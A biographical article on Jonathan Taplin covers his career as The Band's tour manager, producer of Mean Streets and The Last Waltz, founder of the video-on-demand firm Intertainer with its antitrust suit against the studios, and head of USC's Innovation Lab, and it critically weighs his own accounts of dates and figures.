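# Jonathan Taplin: tour manager, film producer and critic of Silicon Valley

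## Touring with Dylan and The Band, and producing Scorsese's films

Jonathan Taplin (born 1947) is an American writer, former film producer, and director emeritus of the Annenberg Innovation Lab at the University of Southern California. His views on technology and AI get attention because he came to them after a long career in music, film and online video, and because he wrote two books attacking the industry's leaders. *Move Fast and Break Things* (2017) is about Google, Facebook and Amazon, and *The End of Reality* (2023) is about Peter Thiel, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen.

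Most of what is known about Taplin's early career comes from his memoir, *The Magic Years* (2021), and from interviews that year in which he told many of the same stories. When Datta (2021), in *Concert for Bangladesh*, asked how he remembered so much and whether he had kept a journal, Taplin answered that he has a very good memory. Several people who appear in the stories endorsed the book. Robbie Robertson, guitarist of the rock group The Band, wrote that he had witnessed a lot of it. The director Martin Scorsese thanked Taplin but mentioned their "conflicts and disagreements". The musician T Bone Burnett wrote "I don't know if the things in this book actually happened", and added that all of it was true. These endorsements are weak evidence because they come from friends. Other witnesses mostly agree with Taplin about who did what, but he is much less reliable on dates and numbers.

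### What a tour manager does

Taplin got into the business through Albert Grossman, the manager of Bob Dylan, Janis Joplin and The Band. He told Next Avenue that they met backstage at the Newport Folk Festival in 1965, the summer before he started at Princeton University. He was there to work for another Grossman act, the Jim Kweskin Jug Band. On the Sunday he helped with the amplifiers for Dylan's first electric set because, as he told Jenkins (2025), in *Oscars Watch 2025*, Dylan's one road manager never lifted anything but a guitar case. The day before, the folklorist Alan Lomax had tried to unplug Paul Butterfield's blues band, and he and Grossman had wrestled on the ground. Taplin thinks Dylan decided to play rock when he heard about the fight in the artists' tent, though he calls this a surmise and his accounts differ. He told Jenkins that Grossman brought the story to the tent, but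 told Datta that it was the singer Geoff Muldaur.

While at university, Taplin toured at weekends and in the holidays with Kweskin, Butterfield and the singer Judy Collins. In January 1968 Collins's manager asked him to produce the staging for a Woody Guthrie tribute at Carnegie Hall, where Dylan and The Band played, and there he got to know Robertson. In Taplin's last year at Princeton, Grossman rang to ask him to set up a studio in California, where The Band wanted to record, and then take them on tour.

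Taplin told Caffin (2007), in *An Interview with Jonathan Taplin*, that a tour manager coordinates the bookings, deals with the local promoter in each town, makes sure the money comes in, and supervises the crew. For The Band, that crew was three or four men who drove the trucks, handled the instruments and set up the stage. Taplin did this job from the spring of 1969 through 1971, working four days a week when they were on the road, and had to get the musicians out of bed at nine to catch a plane. He did much of the work by telephone. Before The Band's appearance at Woodstock in August 1969, he read in the newspaper that the festival was a mess and called its producer, Michael Lang. Taplin told Mitchell (2021), in *Jonathan Taplin*, that Lang assured him everything was fine except that no car could get through, and sent a helicopter.

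Two weeks later Dylan played for an hour at the Isle of Wight, his first full-length public concert in three years. Hare and Shale, in *Jonathan Taplin* (2021), the notes to their podcast interview, credit Taplin with organising the appearance. He certainly managed it, but the promoters, two brothers in their early twenties, secured Dylan. A tour manager's work starts after that sort of deal. One of the brothers, Ray Foulk, has described in the Big Issue how he disguised his youth in a series of calls to Dylan's manager, Bert Block. Foulk's *How we got Bob Dylan to play at the Isle of Wight* also describes hiding the singer in a farmhouse on the island, after signing an agreement to keep the press away. The photographer Eric Hayes, in *Bob Dylan*, remembers the programme running late because too many people had passes to the press enclosure, where the press ended up sitting in each other's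 laps.

Taplin's work on the Concert for Bangladesh, on 1 August 1971, was closer to a producer's job. George Harrison of the Beatles sometimes stayed at Taplin's house in Woodstock, and one night that spring he said he wanted to raise money for refugees from the war in East Pakistan. Taplin told Datta that he suggested booking Madison Square Garden, the biggest hall available, and filling its 17,000 seats twice in one day. The next day they went to Allen Klein, then the Beatles' manager, and booked the hall for two days, the first for building the stage and checking the sound. Harrison recruited the musicians himself, by telephone. Aradillas, introducing Taplin to readers, says he organised and produced the whole event, but Taplin's own account is more modest and easier to believe. He guesses that the concert first raised about half a million dollars, and that the eventual total for Unicef,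 including the record and the film, was 20 or 30 million.

Taplin told Caffin that he left because The Band had more or less stopped touring and he needed to make more of a living. He also said he was tired of 2 a.m. calls about musicians who had driven into trees.

### Two royalties from one record

A recording earns money in two ways, and Taplin's later argument about the internet depends on the difference between them. A *recording royalty* goes to the performers on a record when it sells or, in some settings, when someone plays it. A *songwriting royalty* goes to the song's credited writers, whoever performs it. Robertson wrote "The Night They Drove Old Dixie Down", and Levon Helm, the drummer, sang it. When The Band's record sold, all five members had a claim on the recording royalty, and Robertson also had the songwriting royalty. When Joan Baez had a hit with the song in 1971, only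 Robertson earned money from it, as its writer.

Recording income depends mainly on sales. Songwriters are also paid through collecting societies, chiefly ASCAP and BMI in the United States, which charge shops, bars and broadcasters for playing music and pass on the fees. When a bar plays a record by The Band, the songwriter is paid through one of these societies, but the group receives nothing for the recording.

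Robertson wrote most of The Band's songs. Helm shares the credit for a few, including "Life Is a Carnival", although Taplin told Datta that Helm "didn't write any song". Robertson's share grew because, by Taplin's account, Richard Manuel and Rick Danko wrote more in the early days and then largely stopped. So when file-sharing cut into record sales after 1999, it affected the five men very unequally, and Taplin later used Helm's lost income as his main example of the harm.

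### *Mean Streets*

Reference works often state that Taplin moved to Los Angeles in early 1973 and met Scorsese there. That would leave only a few months to finance, shoot, edit and sell a film that played at the New York Film Festival at the start of October. Taplin's own accounts don't settle the dates. He told Caffin that he went west in 1971 and met Scorsese in "late '73", which is impossible, and told Datta that he went in late 1972.

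After the Bangladesh concert, Taplin travelled to France to seek a job as the Rolling Stones' tour manager, but changed his mind and went back to Los Angeles. About three months later, he told Mitchell, Mick Jagger asked him for ideas for the cover of *Exile on Main Street*, and he suggested the photographer Robert Frank. The album came out in May 1972, and Invisible Folk Club (2021) also dates the commission to that year. So Taplin was living in Los Angeles by early 1972 at the latest.

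The meeting with Scorsese most likely took place in the same year, after Scorsese had shot *Boxcar Bertha* (1972) for the low-budget producer Roger Corman. In *Robert De Niro, Martin Scorsese, Jodie Foster on Making Taxi Driver*, Scorsese recalls, with an "I think", that he was just beginning to make *Mean Streets* around that time. The Conversation's *1973: a golden year for film that rewrote the rules of cinema* notes that the film includes scenes of the real San Gennaro festival in New York, which is held in September, so that footage must have been shot by September 1972. This doesn't prove when the two men met, because Scorsese could have filmed the festival before he had a producer, and the main shoot is usually dated to April to June 1973. Still, 1972 fits all the evidence except Taplin's answer to Caffin.

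Jay Cocks, a *Time* critic who had written a cover story on The Band, introduced Taplin to Martin Scorsese. (Some accounts credit the actress Verna Bloom, Cocks's wife.) Scorsese came to Taplin's house in an ankle-length leather coat, in 80-degree heat, with the script for *Mean Streets*, then titled *Season of the Witch*, which he had been trying to get made for years. He had written it with Mardik Martin, a friend from New York University, and they worked on it in Martin's car through a cold winter, according to Cinephilia & Beyond's *The impact of Martin Scorsese's 'Mean Streets'*. It follows Charlie, a guilt-ridden young Catholic who collects debts for his mobster uncle, and his friend Johnny Boy, who won't pay his debts. Roger Corman had offered to finance the film if Scorsese made all the characters black. Taplin watched Scorsese's student films, liked them, and put up money instead.

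Taplin told both Datta and, in *Purpose and dignity*, Titze (2021) that he and a friend each put $250,000 into *Mean Streets*, and that his half was basically all the money he had. The friend was almost certainly E. Lee Perry, whom Criterion's *Mean Streets* lists as executive producer and whose name appears with Taplin's and Scorsese's in the production company's name. But in one account Scorsese asked for only $300,000, and some reference works put the final budget at $650,000. Taplin had left The Band because he needed to earn more, so it is also a little odd that he had $250,000 to risk soon afterwards, and he did not explain to either interviewer where it came from. Sean Axmaker's production history, TCM's *Mean Streets* (2009), does agree on the main point, that Taplin found independent money.

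The shoot took 27 days, not the 34 that some biographies give. The best source is Malko's *Looking for the Real Thing*, a profile of Scorsese from the autumn of 1973, in which the director confirms the number and swears never to work to such a schedule again. Someone may have arrived at 34 by adding the week of location work in New York to a total that already included it. Scorsese could work that fast because he had drawn every shot in advance. Taplin told Titze that they managed about 30 set-ups (camera positions with their lighting) a day, while Scorsese's own figure, which Axmaker quotes, is 24. They filmed most of this New York story in Los Angeles, where permits were easier to get and they could use a non-union crew.

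Taplin's lawyer didn't tell him until the film was finished that only six companies in the country could buy it, all of them major studios. Universal saw it first and turned it down as unsuitable for a major studio. Taplin told Mitchell he realized then that he might have lost the whole $500,000. At Warner Bros., the executive John Calley watched the film next to him in a small screening room and bought it when the lights came up, without asking anyone. Taplin and his friend got their money back.

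The reviews were excellent. Pauline Kael of *The New Yorker* called the film "a true original of our period, a triumph of personal filmmaking". Malko reports full theaters in New York, even on a Sunday with World Series baseball and professional football, but Axmaker says the runs elsewhere were short. *Harper's* had approved Malko's profile but then rejected it, apparently because the editors doubted that Scorsese would become important.

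Taplin, a first-time producer, told Caffin that the job was to get the money together, hire all the people, find a distributor, and do everything the director doesn't do. He raised the money and found the distributor, but Scorsese did much of the hiring, bringing back many of his crew from *Boxcar Bertha*, who already knew how to work cheaply. Taplin did take part in the casting. In an interview with Seitz (2024), *This Guy, He's Got Something Going On*, the actor David Proval remembers reading for Scorsese and Taplin in a restaurant on Sunset Boulevard. He was sure he had failed because Scorsese never looked up, but Taplin called him at three in the morning to say that he had the part. Aradillas also calls Taplin the film's de facto music supervisor. That may be true of the business side, but the songs were the ones Scorsese grew up with, and he has said that the images came to him from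 the music.

The money mattered more than any of this because it came without Corman's condition. Taplin likes to say he was too naive to know the Hollywood rule about using other people's money. A producer who knew the rule, and knew there were six possible buyers, would probably have turned the film down.

### *The Last Waltz*

Taplin returned briefly to touring to prepare the first three shows of Dylan and The Band's 1974 tour. His next big project with The Band was their farewell concert, at the Winterland Ballroom in San Francisco on Thanksgiving Day, 25 November 1976. The concert was Robertson's idea. Manuel had been badly hurt in a boating accident early that year, and Robertson, who had come to think of touring as dangerous, wanted The Band to continue only as a studio group. The others did not agree. Bill Graham, the promoter whose hall it was, organised the evening with more than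 300 workers, a turkey dinner for an audience of 5,000, and a stage set from the San Francisco Opera's *La traviata*. The guests included Dylan, Joni Mitchell, Neil Young, Van Morrison and Muddy Waters.

Robertson had first thought of recording the concert on 16 mm, a cheap format, and he approached Scorsese only about six weeks before the date. Scorsese turned it into a studio-scale production with seven 35 mm cameras, and used each song's lyrics to plan the lighting and camera moves. Scorsese was then directing *New York, New York* for United Artists under an exclusive contract. Taplin told Caffin that they therefore planned the concert film at night, kept quiet about it, and went to San Francisco for the holiday weekend to shoot it. Over the next couple of months they added interviews and staged songs with the Staple Singers and Emmylou Harris, who had missed the concert.

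Taplin says he introduced Scorsese to Robertson. Robertson says he called Scorsese himself because he knew his work on the *Woodstock* documentary. In a third version, Taplin suggested Scorsese, and Rock Brynner, another associate of The Band, made the introduction. These accounts could all be partly true, and in each of them Scorsese was the obvious choice because of his use of rock songs in *Mean Streets*.

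Warner Bros. agreed to finance the film on condition that Dylan appeared in it. During the interval Dylan said he did not want to be filmed, because he had a film of his own coming out. Helm later estimated that more than a million dollars was at stake. Taplin had once run Dylan's appearances, but he had no influence over him now, and neither did Robertson or Scorsese. They sent Graham to the dressing room. With about five minutes to go, they heard that they could film Dylan's last two songs. In Graham's memoir, Taplin credits him with solving the problem.

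Graham produced the concert. Robertson conceived it, chose guests who had influenced the group, and took the producer's credit on the film. Taplin was the film's executive producer, which he told Caffin is "just a title", adding that he had worked on both the concert and the film. Hare and Shale credit him with producing both, which overstates his role in the concert. The best evidence that his role in the film was more than a title is Scorsese's endorsement of *The Magic Years*, which names Taplin as the person who made *Mean Streets* and *The Last Waltz* possible. United Artists released the film in April 1978. It earned only about $340,000 in its original run, but many critics now rank it among the best concert films.

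Helm hated the film. In his autobiography, *This Wheel's on Fire* (1993), he accuses Scorsese and Robertson of making the rest of The Band look like Robertson's backing musicians, and complains that Manuel and Garth Hudson hardly appear. Taplin denies any conspiracy. He points out that the interviews in the film helped Helm get acting parts in *Coal Miner's Daughter* and *The Right Stuff*, and he told Caffin that the anger "all came later". Taplin is not a neutral witness, since he said in the same conversation that he saw Robertson all the time and had not seen Helm for years. He told Datta that Helm turned against the film because he was angry about money after the file-sharing service Napster destroyed the value of recordings. The dates don't support this explanation, because Napster launched in 1999, six years after Helm published his complaints.

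### Later films

Taplin moved between music and film, working with Burnett's group the Alpha Band, and then produced steadily. Aradillas lists *Under Fire* (1983), a drama about journalists in a revolution, the teenage science-fiction comedy *My Science Project* (1985), and Wim Wenders's *Until the End of the World* (1991). FlickList's *Jonathan T. Taplin* adds the mountaineering film *K2* (1991) and, as executive producer, Gus Van Sant's *To Die For* (1995). He also worked on Shelley Duvall's television series *Faerie Tale Theatre*, mentioned in Titze's *Joyous rebellion* (2021). Jenkins counts 12 feature films and 26 hours of television documentary between 1974 and 1996. The documentaries include *The Prize*, on the oil industry, and *Cadillac Desert*, on water in the American West, both for public television. In the 1980s, he also took a job at the investment bank Merrill Lynch.

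## Merrill Lynch, Intertainer and the lawsuit against the studios

Taplin got into finance through Disney. In 1983 he was in Africa producing a dinosaur film for the company, *Baby: Secret of the Lost Legend*, and he read Disney's public accounts while he was there. He explained in Vanity Fair's *How the Deal Was Done* (1985) that people on location have a lot of time to read. He decided that the shares were cheap at about $48. The film division had been losing $30 million a year, and he expected *Splash*, a comedy then in production, to bring in at least that much. He took the idea to Richard Rainwater, who ran investments for the Bass brothers, an oil family in Fort Worth, Texas. Rainwater agreed but had already committed the Basses' money to Texaco.

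In March 1984 the financier Saul Steinberg began buying Disney shares, and by early May he owned 12.2 percent, according to Time's *Greenmailing Mickey Mouse*. Taplin thought Steinberg would break up the company and sell the pieces. By then the Basses had sold their Texaco stake, and Taplin says he went to Disney's chairman, Ray Watson, and proposed them as friendly shareholders who could afford a fight. Rainwater worked out a plan for Disney to buy Arvida, a Florida land developer the Basses controlled, with about $200 million of new shares. This would reduce every existing holder's percentage, including Steinberg's, and many of the new shares would go to people who supported the board. Taplin also tracked down Watson, who was staying in a New York hotel under a false name while he looked for a different rescuer.

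The Los Angeles Times' *Arvida Appears a Hit for Disney in Spite of Strains*, published two years later, credits Watson with starting the Arvida deal and doesn't mention Taplin. Watson had once run the Irvine Company, a California land developer, so he could recognize Arvida's appeal without help. Still, Taplin told his version in a national magazine only a year after the events, when everyone in it could have objected. Taplin probably did bring the Basses to Watson, but it is less clear that the deal depended on his involvement.

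The deal also failed to defeat Steinberg, who found new partners and offered $67.50 a share for another large block of stock. In June Disney bought him out at $70.83 a share and added $28 million for his expenses, Time reported, and within days the share price had fallen to $49.50. Wall Street called this kind of payment greenmail. Taplin blames Disney's advisers, who had rejected Sid Bass's suggestion that they offer Steinberg $52 while he was short of money.

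The Basses mattered more afterwards. They raised their stake from about 5.5 percent to nearly 25 percent by October 1984 and backed the change of management that made Michael Eisner chairman. Their holding also kept other raiders away while the new team got started, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bass Family Parts With Disney Stock*. Friedman writes in *Meet the Master of Reinvention* that Taplin and the Basses helped Disney "stave off" Steinberg. This gives them too much credit for stopping Steinberg, but the Basses did help keep Disney independent.

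In November 1985, Vanity Fair described Taplin as a vice president at Merrill Lynch Capital Markets, working on mergers and acquisitions in entertainment. He therefore joined after the Disney affair, in which he had acted as a producer with good contacts rather than as a banker, and he later returned to making films. He was enthusiastic about the new job and compared it to rock and roll in 1968. A 2017 Guardian profile places the job after his films of the 1990s, about a decade too late.

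### How Intertainer delivered a film

Early in 1996 Taplin saw a demonstration of a cable modem, a device that carries internet data over a cable television line. He had been working with Microsoft on an entertainment website for dial-up connections, which were far too slow for films. He called the demonstration his "a-ha" moment in *Was Movie Service's Failure a Studio Plot?*, a Los Angeles Times column from June 2003. In 1996 he founded Intertainer with Richard Baskin, who had composed the score for *Nashville*, and Jeremiah Chechik, the director of *Benny & Joon*. They wanted to sell *video on demand*, a service that lets a viewer start a chosen film at any time over a cable or internet connection. Existing pay-per-view channels started films at fixed times, and viewers couldn't pause them.

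Intertainer ran its first trials over Pacific Bell's high-speed telephone lines in northern California, then tested with Comcast's cable subscribers, and had a service for personal computers by 1998. In October 2001 it began selling the internet version in 35 cities. Until then, according to Streaming Media's *Intertainer Rolls Out VOD Services*, the company had offered that version only in Cincinnati.

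Intertainer needed a licence from the studio for each film. Studios release a film to cinemas, then on video, then to pay-per-view, and Intertainer could show it about 30 to 40 days after it reached the video shops, according to Tedesco in *Intertainer intros VOD on Web*. Intertainer then compressed the film into a digital file, using Microsoft's software and copy protection. At the rate it chose, 500 kilobits for each second of film, a two-hour film came to about 450 megabytes. The company Akamai held copies on servers close to the viewers, because video at that rate tends to stall if it has to travel far.

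The customer's computer played the film as it arrived, so the connection had to be faster than the film's data rate. Intertainer asked for at least 580 kilobits per second, but many home connections ran at no more than 300. Curt Marvis, who ran the rival service CinemaNow, told Streaming Media that Intertainer had excluded 90 percent of broadband users. Marvis had a reason to exaggerate, but an Intertainer executive admitted that the decision limited the company in the short term.

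Customers paid $7.99 a month for a selection of television programmes. For an extra $3.99 they could watch a new film for 24 hours, or an older one for $2.99. Under the original contracts the studio and Intertainer split the $3.99 equally. Taplin told the Los Angeles Times that on those terms he could have broken even with 175,000 subscribers.

### Backers, customers and the claim to be first

Tech Monitor reported in 1998 that Comcast, Intel, NBC, Sony and the telephone company US West had invested in Intertainer. By 2000, Widescreen Review also listed Merrill Lynch, Taplin's former employer, as an investor. Microsoft bought 20 percent of the company that year and owned 30 percent by October 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intertainer, Adelphia in Pact*. Fritz (2002) estimated in *Intertainer Shuts Down* that the company raised about $125 million in total.

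By 2000 Intertainer had licences from every major studio except Paramount, but it offered a smaller choice of films than its publicity implied. The launch announcement from Microsoft (2001) advertised 70,000 hours of material. Taplin told the Los Angeles Business Journal, for *Bypassing Venture Capitalists, Area Tech Firms Boost Funding*, that customers could choose from about 200 films at any one time, so most of that material can't have been films. The announcement did not list Sony among the suppliers, even though Sony owned shares in Intertainer.

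The subscriber figures are hard to compare. Screen Daily reported 40,000 in April 2001, when the company hoped to reach 260,000 by the end of the year. Some time after the October launch, Taplin claimed almost 30,000 subscribers who paid the monthly fee, apparently excluding cable customers. In September 2002 the company claimed 125,000 on the internet and another 35,000 through Comcast. Fritz gives 147,000 sign-ups since the launch and warns that nobody outside the company knew how many had stayed for more than a month. The highest total, 160,000, is below Taplin's break-even point and 100,000 short of the target for the end of 2001.

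Sound & Vision's *Intertainer Launches Antitrust Suit* calls Intertainer "one of the first" video-on-demand services on the internet, which is about right, and it was probably the first to offer so many major-studio films online. The publisher of Taplin's memoir calls it the internet's first video-on-demand service and dates it to the 1990s. In 1998 the trade press described it as the first to aim on-demand programmes at home computers over fast connections, but Widescreen Review explained in 2000 that the service bypassed the internet and ran directly over cable and telephone lines. When Intertainer opened on the open internet in 2001, CinemaNow was already renting films there, even to people with dial-up modems. Microsoft claimed that year only that Intertainer was the first widely available service to offer premium content at better-than-VHS quality to broadband-connected computers.

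### The suit against Sony, Warner and Universal

*Antitrust* is the US law against monopolies and against agreements between competitors that restrict trade. A film studio acting alone can generally charge what it likes for its films or refuse to license them. But an agreement between studios on prices is price-fixing, and an agreement not to supply a particular customer is a group boycott. Competitors may set up a company together, which sometimes gives customers something new but also gives the competitors a place to make illegal agreements. Intertainer therefore had to show that the studios had acted together, not just that they had treated it badly.

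In August 2001 Sony, Warner Bros., Universal, MGM and Paramount announced a joint online film service, which they later named Movielink. Taplin says the studios' terms had started to get worse around the middle of that year. One after another they demanded 60 percent of each rental and advances of up to $2 million a year. Sixty percent of a $3.99 rental is about $2.39. To cover a $2 million advance, Intertainer would have needed about 835,000 rentals of one studio's films in a year, or nearly six for every person who ever signed up.

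The studios also withdrew films, and Warner's selection fell from 80 titles in 2001 to six a year later. According to the complaint, some studios cited digital security or doubts about whether they had the rights to put a film's music online. A Sony executive allegedly replied "You will find out soon" when Intertainer asked why Sony had declined to renew its contract.

Intertainer sued Sony, AOL Time Warner and Vivendi Universal in federal court in Los Angeles in September 2002. These were the three Movielink partners whose studios had contracts with Intertainer; it did not sue MGM or Paramount. Pinsent Masons' *Movie download business sues Hollywood studios* reported that the complaint accused them of price-fixing and a group boycott. Under the alleged scheme, the studios, as owners of Movielink, would in effect negotiate licence fees with themselves. They could set those fees high at little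 cost, since they owned the company paying them, and then present them to every other service as the market rate. Taplin also accused Sony of using its seat on Intertainer's board to pass confidential information to Movielink.

The suit asked the judge to make the studios give up their shares in Movielink. Before the judge ruled, Taplin announced that Intertainer, which had once employed 80 people, would close its service on 23 October and lay off ten of its remaining 15 employees, according to Next TV's *Intertainer No Longer Intertaining*. Movielink opened on 12 November with 170 films.

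Sony's spokeswoman, Susan Tick, answered that the studios had created Movielink to give people a legal way to download films before piracy took hold, as it had in music. She said Sony dealt with Movielink at arm's length, as it did with any other distributor. Warner's spokeswoman called the suit "ludicrous". Taplin had some support from Josh Bernoff, an analyst at Forrester Research, who thought one of Movielink's main purposes was to help the studios get better deals from cable companies.

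CinemaNow, another small service, had short-term deals with MGM, Universal and Warner in October 2002, and Marvis said the studios had become less wary of the internet over the past year. This is evidence against a general boycott, although Fritz suspected that CinemaNow might want to stay on good terms with Hollywood. Robert Moskovits of MovieFlix, a service with 6,300 subscribers, had spent half a million dollars. He thought Intertainer had failed by spending over $100 million on a market that barely existed. The worse terms and the small market could both have contributed to Intertainer's failure, since a large advance hurts a company most when it has few customers.

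The Justice Department had been investigating Movielink since the studios announced it, a year before Taplin sued. Investigators examined whether the venture helped the studios collude or made them less willing to license films to competing services, Intertainer's two main complaints. They interviewed other video-on-demand companies and obtained documents from the studios. The department closed the case in June 2004, explaining in *Justice Department Closes Antitrust Investigation into the Movielink Movies-on-Demand Joint Venture* (2004) that the evidence did not show higher prices or less competition. Each studio set its own prices and release dates on Movielink. The department put the five partners' combined share of US box office at about 50 percent, while Intertainer had claimed 56 percent of the film market for just three of them, so at least one of these figures rests on an unusual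 measure.

This was a serious setback for Taplin's argument, but it did not decide his lawsuit. The department had examined whether competition and consumers in general were harmed, and it published few of the facts it relied on. It did not rule on whether Sony had misused its board seat.

The studios settled in March 2005 for an undisclosed sum, according to BetaNews' *Apple, Google, Napster Sued Over Stores* (2007), so no court decided whether they had conspired, though Taplin has said that he won the case. EE World's *Memory Lane That's Intertainment* dates the settlement to 2006, but it also says the company operated until 2006, four years after the service closed, so the BetaNews report is more reliable. Taplin could reasonably be pleased that the studios paid nine months after the government had cleared their venture. Without knowing the amount, it's impossible to tell whether they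 feared losing or just wanted to end the case. Intertainer never reopened, although Taplin had told the Los Angeles Times that he would reopen "in a second" if he won.

### The patent suits

Intertainer was left with nine patents and no product. At the end of December 2006 it sued Apple, Google and Napster in the Eastern District of Texas, accusing them of infringing a 2005 patent on managing the price and distribution of digital content. Napster was by then a legal music store that had taken over the file-sharing service's name. Taplin told BetaNews that Microsoft and Intel, which competed with some of the defendants, had nothing to do with the decision to sue.

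In August 2011 Intertainer sued Hulu, a streaming service owned by several television and film companies, alleging that it infringed a patent on video that pauses when the viewer opens linked material, such as an advertisement, and then resumes from the same point. In January 2012 a judge refused to dismiss the case, ruling that Intertainer had made a proper claim but not deciding whether Hulu had infringed. Intertainer sued Hulu again in 2013 over a related patent. Hulu challenged that patent before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which found it invalid because somebody had already disclosed the invention. An appeals court agreed in September 2016, as reported in Lexis Legal News' *Federal Circuit Rules For Hulu, Finds Video Distribution Patent Anticipated* (2016).

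Seven months later Taplin published a book that called for breaking up Google. His suit against Google had been about a patent. He first went to court over antitrust against entertainment companies, including the owner of Warner Bros., which had bought *Mean Streets* from him. His backers at the time included technology companies. Microsoft was the largest known shareholder in Intertainer, and in 2001 a federal appeals court had upheld a ruling that Microsoft illegally protected its Windows monopoly.

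## The USC Innovation Lab and Move Fast and Break Things

Taplin began teaching at the University of Southern California as an adjunct professor in January 2004, a little over a year after Intertainer closed, though SAG-AFTRA's *Director Emeritus, USC Annenberg Innovation Lab* gives his years there as 2003 to 2016. In 2008, USC's Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism made him a clinical professor, a title for teachers who come from professional practice. He became director of the school's new Innovation Lab in August 2010. Colin Maclay later ran the lab as executive director, and Taplin is now director emeritus.

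### The lab and its sponsors

The lab opened to the public in November 2010. Students and professors would build prototypes for e-books, televisions and phones, and companies would turn the good ones into products. Taplin had already recruited about 25 faculty members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *USC launches Annenberg Innovation Lab to create social technology prototypes* (2010). The early projects covered internet television, services that use a phone's location, and tools for journalists to search large amounts of data. In *USC Annenberg announces launch of Annenberg Innovation Lab*, Parker quotes Taplin inviting companies to share "what keeps them up at night" and to get to know thousands of students.

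Verizon Wireless, IBM, Levi Strauss and Mattel together contributed $1 million to the lab. The media scholar Henry Jenkins (2011), in *Check Out Student Work from Annenberg Innovation Lab Conference*, called Taplin the project's mastermind and credited his contacts with bringing in the big names. AnnLab, the lab's website, also lists Microsoft and Intel, both former investors in Intertainer, among its sponsors and collaborators. The list includes Paramount, Fox and Warner Bros., whose parent company Taplin had once sued, but not Google, Facebook or Amazon, the companies in the title of his book. It gives no dates or amounts, so it's unclear whether the studios were paying when the lab began to study piracy, which they had an obvious interest in.

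That work started in January 2013 with the first of a series of monthly reports on advertising networks. These companies sell space on thousands of websites at once, so a brand often doesn't know where its ads will appear. According to USC Annenberg's *LA Times features Innovation Lab report linking Google, Yahoo to piracy websites*, the lab used software to identify the networks behind ads on the sites that received the most copyright complaints in Google's published data. The Trichordist's *First USC-Annenberg Brand Supported Piracy Report and Google Response* reports that OpenX ranked first, Google second and Yahoo sixth. In TorrentFreak's *New Report Accuses Google and Yahoo of Funding 'Pirate Sites'*, Google objected that its code on a page doesn't prove that it is paying the site. The objection is fair, because the lab's method identified networks but didn't measure payments.

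Still, the companies reacted. Levi's, one of the lab's founding sponsors, found its ads on file-sharing sites and had its agency remove them. MediaPost's *Brands* reported that Taplin met Google and OpenX, and that both cut their placements by blocking pirate sites much as they already blocked pornographic ones. Neither company was in the next report, but a British firm, Propellerads, had increased its business with pirate sites and moved into first place. In July 2013 Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL backed a voluntary code to keep ads off such sites, with White House support. USC Annenberg's *Innovation Lab Ad Transparency Report linked to top ad networks' move* notes that Jon Healey of the Los Angeles Times pointed out that none of the ten worst networks in the lab's latest report had signed. Taplin expected less scrupulous networks to fill the gap. The reports probably changed how large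 American companies behaved, but there is little sign that pirate sites ran short of advertising.

### The debate with Alexis Ohanian

Taplin had publicly taken up the issue of piracy the year before. On 18 April 2012 he debated Alexis Ohanian, co-founder of the discussion site Reddit, at a Fast Company conference. News had just broken that Levon Helm, The Band's drummer, was close to death from cancer, and Taplin opened by saying "Tonight, Levon Helm is dying, basically broke." He blamed file-sharing. *There's plenty of drama left in the file-sharing debate* (Mitchell, 2012), a report for Fortune, says Ohanian conceded that piracy was a problem and called it "the curse of the benefit that is worldwide, instant distribution". Ohanian proposed that artists find new ways to earn money, especially Kickstarter, where fans pay for a project before the artist makes it.

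Taplin replied that Kickstarter wouldn't fund a Scorsese film. He wanted every internet provider to charge its customers $2 or $3 a month and pay the money into a pool for copyright holders, modeled on ASCAP. With roughly 80 million American households on broadband, this would have raised $2 billion to $3 billion a year. Techdirt's *The Band's Ex-Manager Accuses Reddit Of Profiting From Piracy*, a very hostile account, raises the obvious objection that a levy does nothing about bad contracts. If the pool paid the labels, Helm would have received whatever his label chose to pass on. Techdirt also complains that copyright was never meant as a pension for retired musicians. That is less convincing, because copyright lasts for decades by design, and Taplin's complaint was that people were still listening to Helm's records without paying.

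Ohanian then published an open letter offering to help The Band raise money for one more release. Helm died on 19 April, and Taplin's furious reply appeared the following Monday. Taplin wrote that Helm had only wanted to earn an honest living, and that Ohanian was so clueless he did not know three of the five members were dead. He told Ohanian, "Take your charity and shove it." But according to Fast Company's report, reprinted in C4SIF's *Reddit Cofounder, The Band's Ex-Tour Manager Debate SOPA, Antipiracy* (2012), Ohanian wrote his letter before Helm's death, when three of the five were still alive. Taplin also accused Ohanian of celebrating the file-sharing site Pirate Bay, which Mitchell says Ohanian never did.

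### Levon Helm's income

Helm's story became the emotional centre of *Move Fast and Break Things*. In *Napster, Spotify and the Fall of the 'Middle-Class Musician'*, an extract from the book, Taplin says that members of The Band went from about $100,000 a year in recording royalties to almost nothing after Napster. In the 2012 debate he had put the earlier income at $150,000 to $200,000. He also said then that the money stopped "eight years ago", or about 2004, whereas in the book he says it ended with Napster, which he places in 2000.

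Streaming did not replace it. The Nation's *The Corporatization of the Web Has Thinned Out Our Culture* reports a rate of $0.0048 per Spotify stream. At that rate, 100,000 streams pay $480, and it takes about 21 million to earn $100,000. A performer would usually need more, because Spotify generally pays the owner of the recording, usually a label, which then pays the musicians under their contract. If a label passed on 20 percent and five members split it equally, the group would need about 520 million streams for each member to earn $100,000.

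Taplin's account of what musicians used to earn is harder to accept. He writes that the songwriters of an eleven-track LP shared 22 cents a copy, while the performers' royalty could be as high as $2.50. An LP sold for about $5 in 1969, and record companies did not normally give performers half the retail price. Even at $2.50 a copy, The Band would have had to sell 200,000 albums a year for each of its five members to earn $100,000. That might have happened in the best years of the CD, when fans were replacing their old records, but it seems unlikely that a back catalogue would sell that well for two decades.

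John Simon, who produced the first two albums and had a one-sixth share of the first record deal, gave a rare outside figure. He told Elmore Magazine's *Band Producer John Simon Talks Levon Helm, Robbie Robertson* that by 1976 he had not been paid for a long time. Robertson sent him $64,000 and asked him to give up all future royalties on both albums. A private settlement between neighbours is weaker evidence than an audit, but this one suggests much smaller sums than Taplin's, at least before CDs.

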